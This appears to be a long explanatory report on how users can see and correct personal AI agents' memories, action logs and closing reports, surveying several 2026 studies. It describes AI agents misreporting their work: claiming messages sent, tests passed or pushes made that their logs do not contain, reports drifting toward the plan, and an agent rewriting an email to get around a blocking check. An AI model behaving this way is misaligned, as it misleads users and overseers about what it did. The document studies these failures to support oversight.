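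Nine colleagues of the researchers are too few to establish this. The confidence interval for the recall rating runs from 50.0% to 81.5%, so even that result may be no better than the midpoint. Seven of the nine usually talked to Lita for less than five minutes per session. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa couldn't check whether the people who lost the most observations gave different ratings. A score of 50% for understanding could reflect the observations Lita kept, or just indifference. The fault is in the code and the logs, so it doesn't depend on the sample size. But this was one agent, audited by its own developers, so we can't infer how often other agents have similar faults.

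### What a list of current entries can't show

Lita's list did not include the entries Lita had discarded. Features such as Gemini's memory history and OpenClaw's saved earlier versions partly fill this gap. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that agents also report how many entries they have written, merged and kept. If Lita had displayed "61 observations recorded, 12 kept, 0 merged", a user might at least have asked why.

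Users couldn't tell from a count whether the software had merged the right entries. Two members of the research team labelled 100 pairs of Lita's self-descriptions, and they agreed on whether the second entry was redundant barely more often than by chance. An agent that merges two entries may therefore lose a distinction that the user would have kept.

A memory page also leaves out inferences that the agent makes without saving them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, some of whom worried that a model could work out their profession or location from their questions. They wanted to see such inferences and delete them, which is possible if the system has saved them. But a model that reads about several postponed dental appointments could conclude that the user is afraid of dentists and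 act on that conclusion without saving it. The user could then delete only the underlying records.

Some entries on the memory page have little effect. Lita kept all 253 facts about its users but retrieved only 39 of them more than once. Users reading the full list could not have told which 39 these were.

Finally, a list of entries doesn't show which answers each one changed. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees complained that ChatGPT announced new memories but "won't tell you which memory was used". ChatGPT now lists sources under some replies, which helps if the user already suspects that a memory influenced the reply. People may not suspect this when the memory affects something they don't think of as personal.

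In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had two models generate 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. For personal websites, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 100 lines of styling code for younger users and 77 for older ones. The researchers also examined a sample of 120 personal websites by hand and found photo galleries in ten, all for older users.

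Entezami and Endres then watched 20 people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen said they had experienced personalization. All of them gave examples of content, such as details ChatGPT already knew from working on their CV, and none mentioned the design or the code. In the experiment with 800 websites, the request included the name and age and memory was empty, so it didn't directly measure the effect of memory. But one of the 20 participants discovered that ChatGPT had saved his date of birth. He could see that line on his memory page and object to it on privacy grounds, but he would have had no reason to connect it with the length of a stylesheet.

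### Few people find the page unprompted

Zhang and colleagues' interviewees were aged 19 to 27, and most were students. Many misunderstood ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as the current chat, and others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data. The first group would see no need for a memory page, and the second might expect deleting an entry to do very little. One interviewee had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another could delete memories but doubted that the company would remove them from its database.

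These people protected themselves mainly by controlling what they typed. They left out bank details and identity numbers, or removed identifying information before pasting text into a chat. When ChatGPT kept returning to an outdated requirement for some code, one person gave up and started again in "a completely new environment". Several interviewees mentioned using ChatGPT 3.5 or 4o, so users of newer versions may understand memory better.

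Entezami and Endres found somewhat more awareness among their 20 participants, who were aged 19 to 36 and had used ChatGPT for at least a year. Fifteen knew that information could carry over between chats, and 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. After the website task, the researchers asked everyone to look through their saved memories in private. Six had none, because they had turned memory off or ChatGPT had not created any. The other 14 generally found their memories accurate, though several noticed outdated entries or trivial details from one-off conversations. This is good evidence that people can spot problems when they read the entries, but it doesn't show how many would have opened the page unprompted.

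Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, came closer to testing that. They recruited 15 people who used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an AI to forget something. Each received a fictional scenario based on their own experience, sent a prepared message about it in a mock chat app, and was then asked to imagine not wanting the app to keep the information. The app already contained 12 saved memories and eight old conversations. Participants could do whatever they thought appropriate, and the researchers didn't direct them to any particular control.

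With ordinary memory controls, only three of the 15 participants found the memory page. Seven asked the AI to forget, delete or stop retaining the information, two deleted the conversation, and the others tried something else in the chat or took no clear action. The app was unfamiliar, and some participants might have found the page more easily in a product they used every day. But they also had a specific piece of information to remove and a researcher waiting for them to remove it, which is more motivation than most users normally have.

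Asking an AI in a chat to forget something can work. ChatGPT's bio tool, for example, can delete memories. But the model's reply that it has forgotten is only a self-report, so the user has to check the memory store to confirm that the entry is gone.

Some of Xu and colleagues' participants knew about this problem. One asked the AI for confirmation, and another tested whether it could still recall the information. Neither check is conclusive, because a model can fail to mention something that is still stored. A participant who deleted both the memory entries and the conversation was still unsure whether the AI could use their contents.

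Before this experiment, Xu and colleagues had surveyed 146 people about 179 occasions when they wanted an AI to forget something. Many described similar difficulties. They didn't know whether the AI had saved the information, couldn't find the entry in a long list, or deleted it repeatedly and still doubted it was gone. Some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. The survey recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it doesn't show how often users in general run into these problems.

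### Setting rules before the agent saves anything

Xu and colleagues used the survey to design FENCE, a system that keeps chosen kinds of information out of memory. The user selects from 15 categories, including health, finances, romantic relationships and negative self-image, all switched on at first. A language model checks incoming messages against these categories. When it finds a match, FENCE excludes the whole conversation from memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. A banner shows which category triggered the protection, and the user can keep the conversation or allow it into memory.

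The same 15 people did the task with both FENCE and ordinary controls, in varying order. Twelve found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand, and the median rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5. Median trust rose from 3 to 4, and usability from 5.75 to 6.25. Reported mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants still had to choose categories and decide when to make exceptions.

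These results show that people felt they understood FENCE better, not that they predicted its behaviour more accurately. FENCE's setup also explained how it would treat protected and ordinary conversations, so that explanation may account for part of the improvement. Participants used FENCE for only one session, which is too short to tell whether they would keep the rules switched on.

FENCE can also misclassify messages. On 1,300 test messages, its model found about 82% of the category labels that human annotators had assigned, and about 32% of the labels it applied were wrong. A missed message could let sensitive information into memory, and a false alarm could keep out something useful. Even a correct label doesn't always justify excluding the conversation. One participant pointed out that a fictional character's trauma might trigger FENCE even though the writer wanted the AI to remember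 the plot. The same participant objected to excluding a long-running chat because of one sensitive passage when it also held months of unrelated work.

Dash and colleagues would intervene even earlier, by suggesting a less revealing message before the user sends it. Their Attribution Shield turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In tests on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites less revealing than the originals. Such rewriting suits general questions, where the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. But a personal agent often needs the details, since it can't move a dental appointment without knowing whose it is.

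### When an accurate memory is out of date

The FENCE participants wanted to remove information that was true but private. Other users have trouble with outdated information. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One of the eight described a companion that still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. The companion also asked if this person was okay while they were happily singing karaoke, because they had been in a low mood two days before. Another didn't want a temporary mood stored at all, but said that if the companion had to remember it, "one week is enough".

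Correcting the companion in conversation didn't always help. One interviewee asked for an iced drink, and on the next turn the companion reminded them not to have anything cold, applying a stored preference instead of the choice they had just made. The same interviewee said the companion still treated them as guarded even when they expressed themselves openly. Another objected to being treated as introverted in every situation, but said explicit corrections could help.

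The interviewees wanted different kinds of control. One wanted the companion to ask before it used a memory. Another wanted to be able to edit the stored memories and mark entries as outdated, and two others talked about viewing, changing or deleting what the companion had saved. These requests are compatible, because users could correct outdated facts by editing them, and asking first could keep the companion from bringing up an accurate fact when it is unwelcome.

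Guo and colleagues turned these complaints into instructions for a model. Before using a memory, the model has to check that the memory is still valid, that the user permits this use, that it adds something, that the moment is right, and that the conclusion drawn from it isn't too broad. They tested five models on 80 invented scenarios. Two other models compared the replies with those produced under brief ordinary instructions and preferred the new replies by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points.

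In a follow-up with two of the five models, Guo and colleagues removed the advice on memory but kept the general advice on conversation. The full instructions beat this shorter version by only 5.6 and 7.5 points, which suggests that the general advice accounted for much of the original gain. No companion users judged the replies, so we don't know whether people like the interviewees would notice an improvement.

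### Does seeing a memory give people control?

A memory page gives users control over an agent only if they can find the page, recognize a bad entry, change it, and get different behaviour as a result. The studies provide evidence for only some of these steps.

| Study | What people did | What they wanted or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 25 of 65 ChatGPT users asked for at least one memory update in a chat | Not studied |
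| Zhang and colleagues | Withheld details or started again, by their own account | To approve, edit and delete memories, and see which ones ChatGPT used |
| Entezami and Endres | 14 of 20 read their memories when asked, and several noticed outdated entries | One said he would delete his date of birth |
| Xu and colleagues | With ordinary controls, 3 of 15 found the memory page, and at least two deleted an entry | To stop sensitive information from entering memory |
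| Guo and colleagues | Some corrected a companion in conversation, by their own account | To edit the store or have the companion ask first |

There is good evidence that people recognize bad entries when they see them, as Entezami and Endres's participants did with the memories in their own accounts. There is much less evidence that people find the memory page without help. Only three out of 15 did, though all 15 had wanted an AI to forget something.

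There is even less evidence that people correct errors. Xu and colleagues observed participants deleting entries in a mock app, but to remove a fictional secret rather than to fix a mistake. Entezami and Endres report an intention to delete, and Zhang and colleagues report wishes and workarounds. The companion users described correcting real errors, but in conversation and with mixed results. The clearest case of someone correcting a false entry is still the TechRadar reviewer who fixed his list of interests in Gemini.

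None of these studies follows a person from noticing a false entry to correcting it and then getting a different answer as a result. Correcting an entry may not change the answer, because deleted facts often remain in other files and models don't always apply the memories they have.

A visible memory can make people think better of a product even if they never change anything in it. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a chatbot's memory lowered users' assessments when it was hidden and improved them when it was displayed. This gives companies a reason to build memory pages, but it also makes user satisfaction a poor test of whether a page is complete.

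Users would not need to find the memory page if the system showed each memory where it affects an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest footnotes or pop-up notes that explain why the system is using a piece of information. They also suggest holding new memories as "pending" until the user approves them, although they acknowledge that more choices bring more work and fatigue. In the dental errand, a note beside the new appointment could read "Used: works from home on Thursdays, saved in January." A user who had changed jobs in the spring would see the outdated fact in time to move the appointment.

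The reliability of such a note would depend on whether the harness or the model wrote it. The harness can record which entries it inserted into the context window, but not whether the model relied on them. The model can name the entry it relied on, but that would be another self-report.

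## Action logs and the reports agents write about their own work

Users need the action log to check an agent's final message, and how much they can check depends on what each entry contains.

A full log entry contains the time of the call, the tool the model asked for, the arguments (details the model supplied, such as a date or a recipient), and the result or error. If the harness asked for the user's permission, the entry should also include the user's answer. Here is an invented log of the dental errand, in a version where the message to Sam never goes out.

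| Call | Time | Tool | Arguments | Approval | Result or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:07 | Search calendar | "dentist", this week | Not required | Tuesday 14:00 |
| 2 | 10:02:09 | List calendar | Wednesday to Friday | Not required | Thursday free until noon |
| 3 | 10:02:14 | Open web page | Clinic's booking page | Not required | Error: timed out |
| 4 | 10:02:46 | Open web page | Clinic's booking page | Not required | Free: Thursday 9:30, Friday 11:00 |
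| 5 | 10:02:51 | Search calendar | Thursday 9:00–11:00 | Not required | No events |
| 6 | 10:04:27 | Submit web form | Tuesday 14:00 to Thursday 9:30 | User approved | Page returned "confirmed" |
| 7 | 10:04:33 | Update calendar | Dentist, Thursday 9:30 | Not required | Updated |
| 8 | 10:04:36 | Search contacts | "Sam" | Not required | One match |
| 9 | 10:04:38 | Read memory file | "Sam" | Not required | "Partner is Sam, on WhatsApp" |
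| 10 | 10:04:41 | Save draft | "Dentist moved to Thursday 9:30" | Not required | Draft saved |

The agent then writes: "I checked your calendar, moved your dentist to Thursday at 9:30, updated the calendar and told Sam."

The problem is that no call in the log sends a message. A user who skims the log for Sam's name will find it in calls 8 and 9, followed by the text of a message in call 10, and could easily assume that Sam got it. The only error in the log is the timeout in call 3, which did no harm because the agent tried again.

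### Choosing how much to see in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's `/verbose` command, which is off by default, controls how much the chat shows about the agent's tool calls. OpenClawBot's *Thinking Levels*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, describes two further levels. With `/verbose on`, the user gets a separate message for each tool call, with the tool's name and, where available, the file path or command. The harness sends this message when the tool starts, so it doesn't show whether the call succeeded. With `/verbose full`, the harness also sends the tool's output afterwards, cut to a safe length.

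A user who gets uneasy halfway through a run can change the level for the remaining calls. According to the documentation of openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, even normal mode shows a summary of each failed call, though not the raw error text. In the dental errand, the user would see the harmless timeout but wouldn't learn that the message was never sent, because no call to send it failed.

According to OpenClaw's *Debugging*, the `/trace` command displays diagnostic lines from plugins (add-ons), such as debug summaries from the Active Memory plugin, rather than the whole run. Users need `/verbose` to see tool calls and `/reasoning` to see the model's reasoning text.

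These commands change what appears in the chat, but OpenClaw also stores a transcript of each session that the user can read later. According to a skill (a set of instructions for the agent) on SkillsMP, the session files contain timestamps, messages from the user and the model, tool calls, tool results and the cost of each response. The skill instructs the agent to search these files when its user asks about an earlier conversation. The user then doesn't have to read the files, but the answer is another report by the agent on its own work.

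OpenClaw used to keep transcripts as text files but now stores them in a database for each agent, so users can no longer read them with just a text editor. Before it calls the model, OpenClaw trims old tool results from the context window but leaves them in the transcript. By the end of a long run, the model may therefore be writing its closing message without some of the results that the user can still look up.

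The command `openclaw sessions tail` prints a run's recent events as short progress lines. OpenClaw calls this view "intentionally conservative" because it hides prompts, arguments and results. The table shows roughly how call 6, which changed the appointment, would appear at each level.

| View | What the user would see of call 6 |
|---|---|
| `/verbose off` | Nothing |
| `/verbose on` | The tool's name, with a path or command if there is one |
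| `/verbose full` | The same, then the page's response, possibly cut short |
| `openclaw sessions tail` | The tool's name with its arguments hidden, then a status such as "ok" |
| Stored transcript | The time, the call with its arguments, and the result |

If the agent had picked the wrong Thursday, the progress line would still end in "ok". The user would have to open the transcript to be sure of finding the date the agent submitted. OpenClaw's maintenance process prunes stored sessions and their transcripts, so the user can't wait indefinitely to check.

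Hosted agents tend to present a run as steps instead of individual tool calls. The panel in Google's Gemini agent, for example, lists steps and files. This is easier to follow than ten separate tool messages, and the file list gives many users information they will want. But one step called "Reschedule appointment" could cover calls 3 to 6, so the user would need some way to open the step and see which date the agent entered.

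### What even a complete log leaves out

The dental log shows that the agent chose Thursday, but not why it preferred Thursday to Friday. The user's only evidence of the reason is the model's own reasoning text.

A log is also poor evidence of what the agent looked for and failed to find. It does record a search that returns nothing, such as the calendar search in call 5. But if the agent read the clinic's page in call 4 partly to check for a late-change fee and found none mentioned, the log entry would look the same as if the agent had never considered the question.

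Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, describe an agent that missed a discount. They work for Wajo AI, which makes an assistant called Fo, and they tested Fo alongside OpenClaw and three general-purpose language models in a simulated world of shops, clinics and other businesses. One task was to buy a $62 set of candles for no more than $70. The shop's cart page displayed a code for 15% off, but Claude Opus 5.5, running with one sentence of instructions, missed the code in all three attempts and paid full price. In the attempt that the paper quotes, it pressed a "Buy Now" button that placed the order immediately, then correctly told the user that the total was under the limit. If the agent never opened the cart page, its log would show only successful calls and wouldn't contain the code.

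Finally, a log records only what passes through the agent's harness. If the clinic's receptionist cancels the new slot an hour later, call 6 will still read "confirmed". Olieslagers and colleagues could avoid this problem because they controlled both the agent and the simulated businesses it dealt with. They first checked the businesses' own records and every mailbox to see what had happened. They then read the agent's trace, because a paid invoice doesn't show whether the agent asked before paying. An ordinary user can't open the clinic's booking system, so the clinic's emails are the nearest substitute.

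### What a usable record needs

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OpenClaw's settings help users configure the agent more than they help them learn what it accessed. For example, a user who asks for a summary of recent communications may expect the agent to read a few messages, but it might read several channels, retrieve stored preferences, consult a connected account and save new information for later. OpenClaw has session settings, tool restrictions, plugin rules, approvals and context summaries, but the paper concludes that an ordinary user may still struggle to see what the agent accessed, how long the data will remain available, or when it might reappear in another task.

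This list doesn't include `/verbose` or the stored transcripts, both of which record what the agent opened. But they present a run call by call, so users have to work out which accounts the agent touched and whether anything left the computer. Jin and colleagues want a record that shows the task that started the run, the channels and accounts involved, the tools, the memory files read or written, and whether any information left the local environment. For the dental errand, this could be a few lines long, including one showing that the clinic's website received the appointment details.

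*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes an investigator's point of view. In its hypothetical example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day a recipient complains that the email disclosed something private. The paper argues that a record has to meet five requirements before anyone can reach a defensible verdict in such a case.

The first is that the investigator can recover the action itself. A log might show that the agent queried a database but leave out the query and the data it returned. Nian and colleagues therefore separately measure whether an action appears in the record and whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. OpenClaw's progress lines would score well on the first measure but badly on the second.

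The record must also cover the circumstances of the action, including retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a check blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an investigator can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around a rule. They consider recording these circumstances one of the most neglected requirements in current tools.

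The third requirement is that someone can check the record against a rule. Suppose the user has told the agent to ask before it changes any appointment. The dental log has an approval column, so the user can tell whether the agent asked. Without that column, the user could not tell, however many other events the log contained. Nian and colleagues state formally that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries has, the record cannot show whether the agent kept the rule.

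Responsibility is the fourth requirement. The record should link an outcome to everything that contributed to it, including the user's instruction, any other agents and add-ons, and the outside service. If an add-on had picked the Thursday slot but the log named only the agent, the user would look in the wrong place to fix the problem.

The last requirement, integrity, supports the other four, since a record is of little use if someone could have changed it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone can alter an entry undetected. An append-only record doesn't allow entries to be deleted or reordered. A hash-chained record links each entry to the previous one with a code computed from the previous entry's contents, so changing one entry breaks the later links. At the highest level, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without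 trusting the system that produced it.

OpenClaw's transcripts probably have weaker protection than the second level, even though OpenClaw describes transcript events as append-only. Its maintenance process can delete transcripts, and the database is on a computer that the agent may be able to access. Better protection can add little delay. In Nian and colleagues' own tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

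*Auditable Agents* is a position paper written with company audits in mind, and few people will investigate a dental errand as thoroughly as it describes. Its requirements about detail and approvals seem the most useful for a personal agent, because they determine whether the user can check things such as which date the agent entered and whether it asked for approval.

### How much of the log reaches the closing message

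*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what agents said they would do, what they did, and what they reported afterwards. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from 205 code repositories and include 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

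The researchers took the last message of each session as the agent's report. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, extracted the separate claims from each report and the steps from plans written in prose. Some agents also kept a task list, which needed no extraction. To make the plan, log and report comparable, the researchers sorted every item into one of six types: READ (searching and inspecting files), WRITE (creating and editing files), EXECUTE (running commands), NETWORK (fetching things from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and other agents) and OTHER.

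Each session then gives up to three sequences: a plan *P*, a log *L* and a report *R*. In the formulas below, |P|, |L| and |R| are the number of steps in each. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of steps that appear in the same order in two sequences, even if other steps come between them.

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (number of log entries that a claim refers to) / |L|

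Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose the dental agent had first written a plan to check the calendar, change the appointment on the clinic's website, update the calendar and message Sam. If sending a message or a web form counts as NETWORK, the plan becomes READ, NETWORK, WRITE, NETWORK. The log above becomes READ, READ, NETWORK, NETWORK, READ, NETWORK, WRITE, READ, READ, WRITE.

Divergence measures how much of the plan is missing from the log. The first three planned steps appear in the log in order, but no NETWORK call follows the first WRITE, so the longest common subsequence has three steps. Divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The measure ignores additional work, so an agent that did everything it had planned and then took fifty unplanned steps would have a divergence of zero.

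Omission is the share of logged calls that are missing from the report. The closing message makes four claims, and three of them match calls in the log: checking the calendar, changing the appointment and updating the calendar. The claim about telling Sam matches no call, because the agent only saved a draft. The report therefore covers three of the ten calls, and omission is 0.7.

Repair measures how much closer the report is to the plan than to the log. The report lists all four planned steps as done, in the planned order, so its overlap with the plan is 4/4. Its overlap with the log is 3/4. Repair is therefore 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A positive value means the report is closer to what the agent intended than to what it did.

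On average, reports in the real sessions referred to 9.4% of the agents' actions (an omission score of 0.906). Much of this omission is because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a typical report could have referred to at most 6.8% of the log. "I corrected the spelling in all twelve files" would count as a reference to one edit, although a reader would learn about all twelve.

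Omissions matter more when the action is hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. About 0.3% of the calls matched patterns for such commands. A report that always mentioned these could still serve its reader well even if it left out every file the agent read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give a separate figure for how often reports left these commands out.

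They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 again to test how much of the log could be reconstructed from the report alone. The model listed the types of action that each report implied, and the researchers scored its list against the log. The average F1 score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions. F1 combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that the list included.

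This score can be generous, as the dental report shows. A reader would list one READ, one WRITE and two NETWORK actions from the report. The log contains at least that many of each, so all four would count as correct, and the F1 would be 0.57. But one of the NETWORK actions is the message to Sam, which the agent never sent. It still counts as correct because the score compares only the number of actions of each type. Even with this leniency, the real reports scored about 0.2.

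Readers also can't tell from a sparse report that something went wrong. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is statistically clear but far too small to notice while reading.

### When the agent leaves its plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure divergence in 2,646 sessions where the agent had stated a plan. Divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. This wasn't a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan. An agent that reads the code and finds a planned step unnecessary should drop it.

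The repair score measures how far a report favours the plan over the log. Its median was zero across the 2,327 sessions that had all three, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.548. The median report was closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when they had departed furthest, which is when users most need to know what the agent did.

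Some of this pattern may come from how the measures are calculated, since both formulas include the log. A log that is short, or made up almost entirely of one type of action, can't contain much of the plan or the report, which raises both divergence and repair. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report left 95% of the effect in place. This addresses the problem of short logs, but doesn't fully address logs dominated by one type of action.

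A report can also have a positive repair score when every claim in it is true. For example, an agent might plan to message Sam and then update the calendar, do these in the opposite order, and report them in the planned order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make no claim about intent, and they say their data can't explain why the drift occurs. They mention the possibility that the model uses its plan as an outline for the summary.

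### Reports of work that the log doesn't contain

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to measure how often reports made unsupported claims. Simple rules matched some claims to the log by file name or command, and the language model judged most of the rest. It found no support for 35.3% of claims. The researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, without seeing what it had decided, and agreed with it only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

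When the model and the human check disagreed, the model was usually the more lenient. It found support for 67% of the 99 claims, and the human check for 36%. In the dental errand, a judge this lenient might accept the saved draft as evidence that the agent had told Sam. The researchers drew no conclusions from the 35.3%, which they think is too low. The hand-checked figure can't replace it, because they chose the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict, not to represent all reports.

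The omission figure relies partly on the same judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that the judge's leniency could only make reports look more complete than they are. This is mostly right, but in seven of the 99 cases the judge rejected a claim that passed the human check.

Three agents reported plausible results that no action in their logs would have produced. One said that all tests passed, but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with a command that checks their status. A third said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), though according to its log it had only inspected existing work.

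A claim can be true even if the log has no entry for it, since effects can occur outside the harness. Some projects, for example, run their tests automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. But users can still treat a missing entry as a reason to check the claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verifies. In the dental errand, the interface would mark the words "told Sam" because the agent never called a tool that sends messages.

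All of these sessions involved coding agents. The researchers looked for other data but rejected one collection of phone tasks because it recorded taps and screen positions but nothing the agent had written. Most errands involve far fewer actions than a programming session, so reports on them would probably cover a larger share of the log, as the dental report does. It is harder to guess whether those reports would contain fewer false claims.

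Some direct evidence about personal agents comes from a study by Shapira and others, cited by Olieslagers and colleagues, in which researchers tried to make live OpenClaw agents misbehave. Some of the agents reported tasks as done when the state of the system showed they were not. These were case studies, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

Their own experiment comes closer to measuring a rate. Each agent attempted eight tasks three times, and each task tempted it to state something without a source. The researchers counted invented facts, facts attributed to the wrong person, misstated sources, and reports of orders that were never placed. OpenClaw made such a claim in 4 of 23 usable runs, and Fo in none of 20. Three language models given only a sentence of instructions did so in 4 of 22, 5 of 22 and 7 of 23.

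Wajo AI sells Fo, built the test and employs everyone who ran it, so the comparison needs an independent repeat. Twenty runs is also a very small sample, and Fo's true rate could be as high as 14% by the paper's calculation. The count combines several kinds of unfounded statement, so it doesn't show how many were false reports of finished work.

Some reports in the same experiment revealed the agent's mistake. A simulated user, Evan, asked GLM 5.3 Flash to leave his wife, Noor, off all emails to tradespeople. The model agreed, then copied her on an email to a tile studio in all three attempts. In the attempt that the paper quotes, it wrote in its closing message that Noor was copied. Evan could have caught the error by reading that sentence, although the email would already have reached her.

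## Whether people find an agent's mistakes by reading its log

A careful reader of the dental log could work out that Sam never got the message, because none of the ten calls sends one. It is less certain that an ordinary user would notice. Researchers have begun to test this by giving people an agent's work, some of it wrong, and recording which errors they catch.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies with twelve people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents, and eight took part in two of the studies. They used Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace, meaning everything it shows of a run, combines screenshots captured by software with the agent's own list of planned steps, descriptions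 of each action and summaries of groups of actions.

### Running three tasks at once

In one study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at the same time. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser, take over the controls or start again. Even so, the result was wrong in 16 of the 31 attempts that reached one.

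The aquarium task went worst, with ten wrong results in twelve attempts. It involved a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who planned four visits in a year. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six users noticed the estimate, and none of those three got the right answer.

The trace itself was wrong in the one failed pizza order. The user had asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

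Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or checked further only when something in it seemed unlikely, so they would have no reason to check a plausible estimate of a ticket price. One person saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Nine of the twelve participants complained that the trace's text, screenshots or plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to a meaningful step.

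Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, and newer models would probably do better on them, so the 16 wrong results don't measure how often agents fail in general. The total also combines errors that users overlooked with errors they noticed but couldn't fix. The three unnoticed estimates are more relevant to the value of a trace, although three people is a very small sample.

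### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

A shorter trace might help when the full one is too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to condense it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. A citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification display was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent might assume that the family won't bring guests.

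Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, imagined coming back to a finished task and judged whether the result was correct. They could also answer that they didn't have enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available. Each display came with one right answer and two wrong ones.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
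|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People were much better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. Even with the specification display, they misjudged wrong answers about a third of the time.

The ranking of the three displays is less certain than the percentages make it look. The figures for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so six verdicts separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent longest with the specification display and opened the original trace eight times while using it, versus four times for the flowchart and twice for citations, so some of its advantage could come from the extra checking. The times include thinking aloud and typing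 answers, so they don't measure how long checking takes at home.

On average, participants ranked the full trace as their least preferred display. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would support checking, the full trace came first because of its detail. They seem to have wanted that detail available without having to read all of it.

### Why a plausible process is convincing

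People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by citing the agent's process. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another thought the process looked reasonable because they could imagine following a similar one. Six of the twelve gave reasons of this kind. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues regard this as the study's clearest pattern of overreliance, which means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong.

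The aquarium task shows why this reasoning fails. The sensible plan is to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, look up the pass prices and subtract. An agent can follow that plan and still get the wrong answer by guessing one price. In a flowchart, a box labelled "Find youth price" could look the same whether the agent found the price or made it up. This kind of mistake becomes harder to see as a display condenses the run further into its main steps.

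Seeing the agent's process still helps people catch some errors. One participant saw from an overview that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required, and correctly rejected the result. Another remarked that the flowchart couldn't reveal an error unless one of the steps rested on a wrong assumption. An overview can show that the agent took the wrong approach, but to find a badly executed step, users usually have to open the page or screenshot behind it.

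Participants also treated the mere presence of evidence as a reason to trust the answer. One wrongly accepted a result after seeing the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. When several screenshots supported a claim, some people didn't look at every one. Six participants at some point believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something important.

People struggled when the display left out the agent's process. Participants described the specification display as "very torn apart" from its context and "too discrete". One participant found citations difficult because they could present the steps in reverse order. This person normally looked for an early mistake, since everything after it would be unreliable, and couldn't do that if the steps were out of sequence.

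One advantage of the specification display was that, unlike the other two, it showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One participant ranked it first for this reason, saying that the others gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any". Action logs are also poor at showing what an agent failed to find.

### The same errors, found faster

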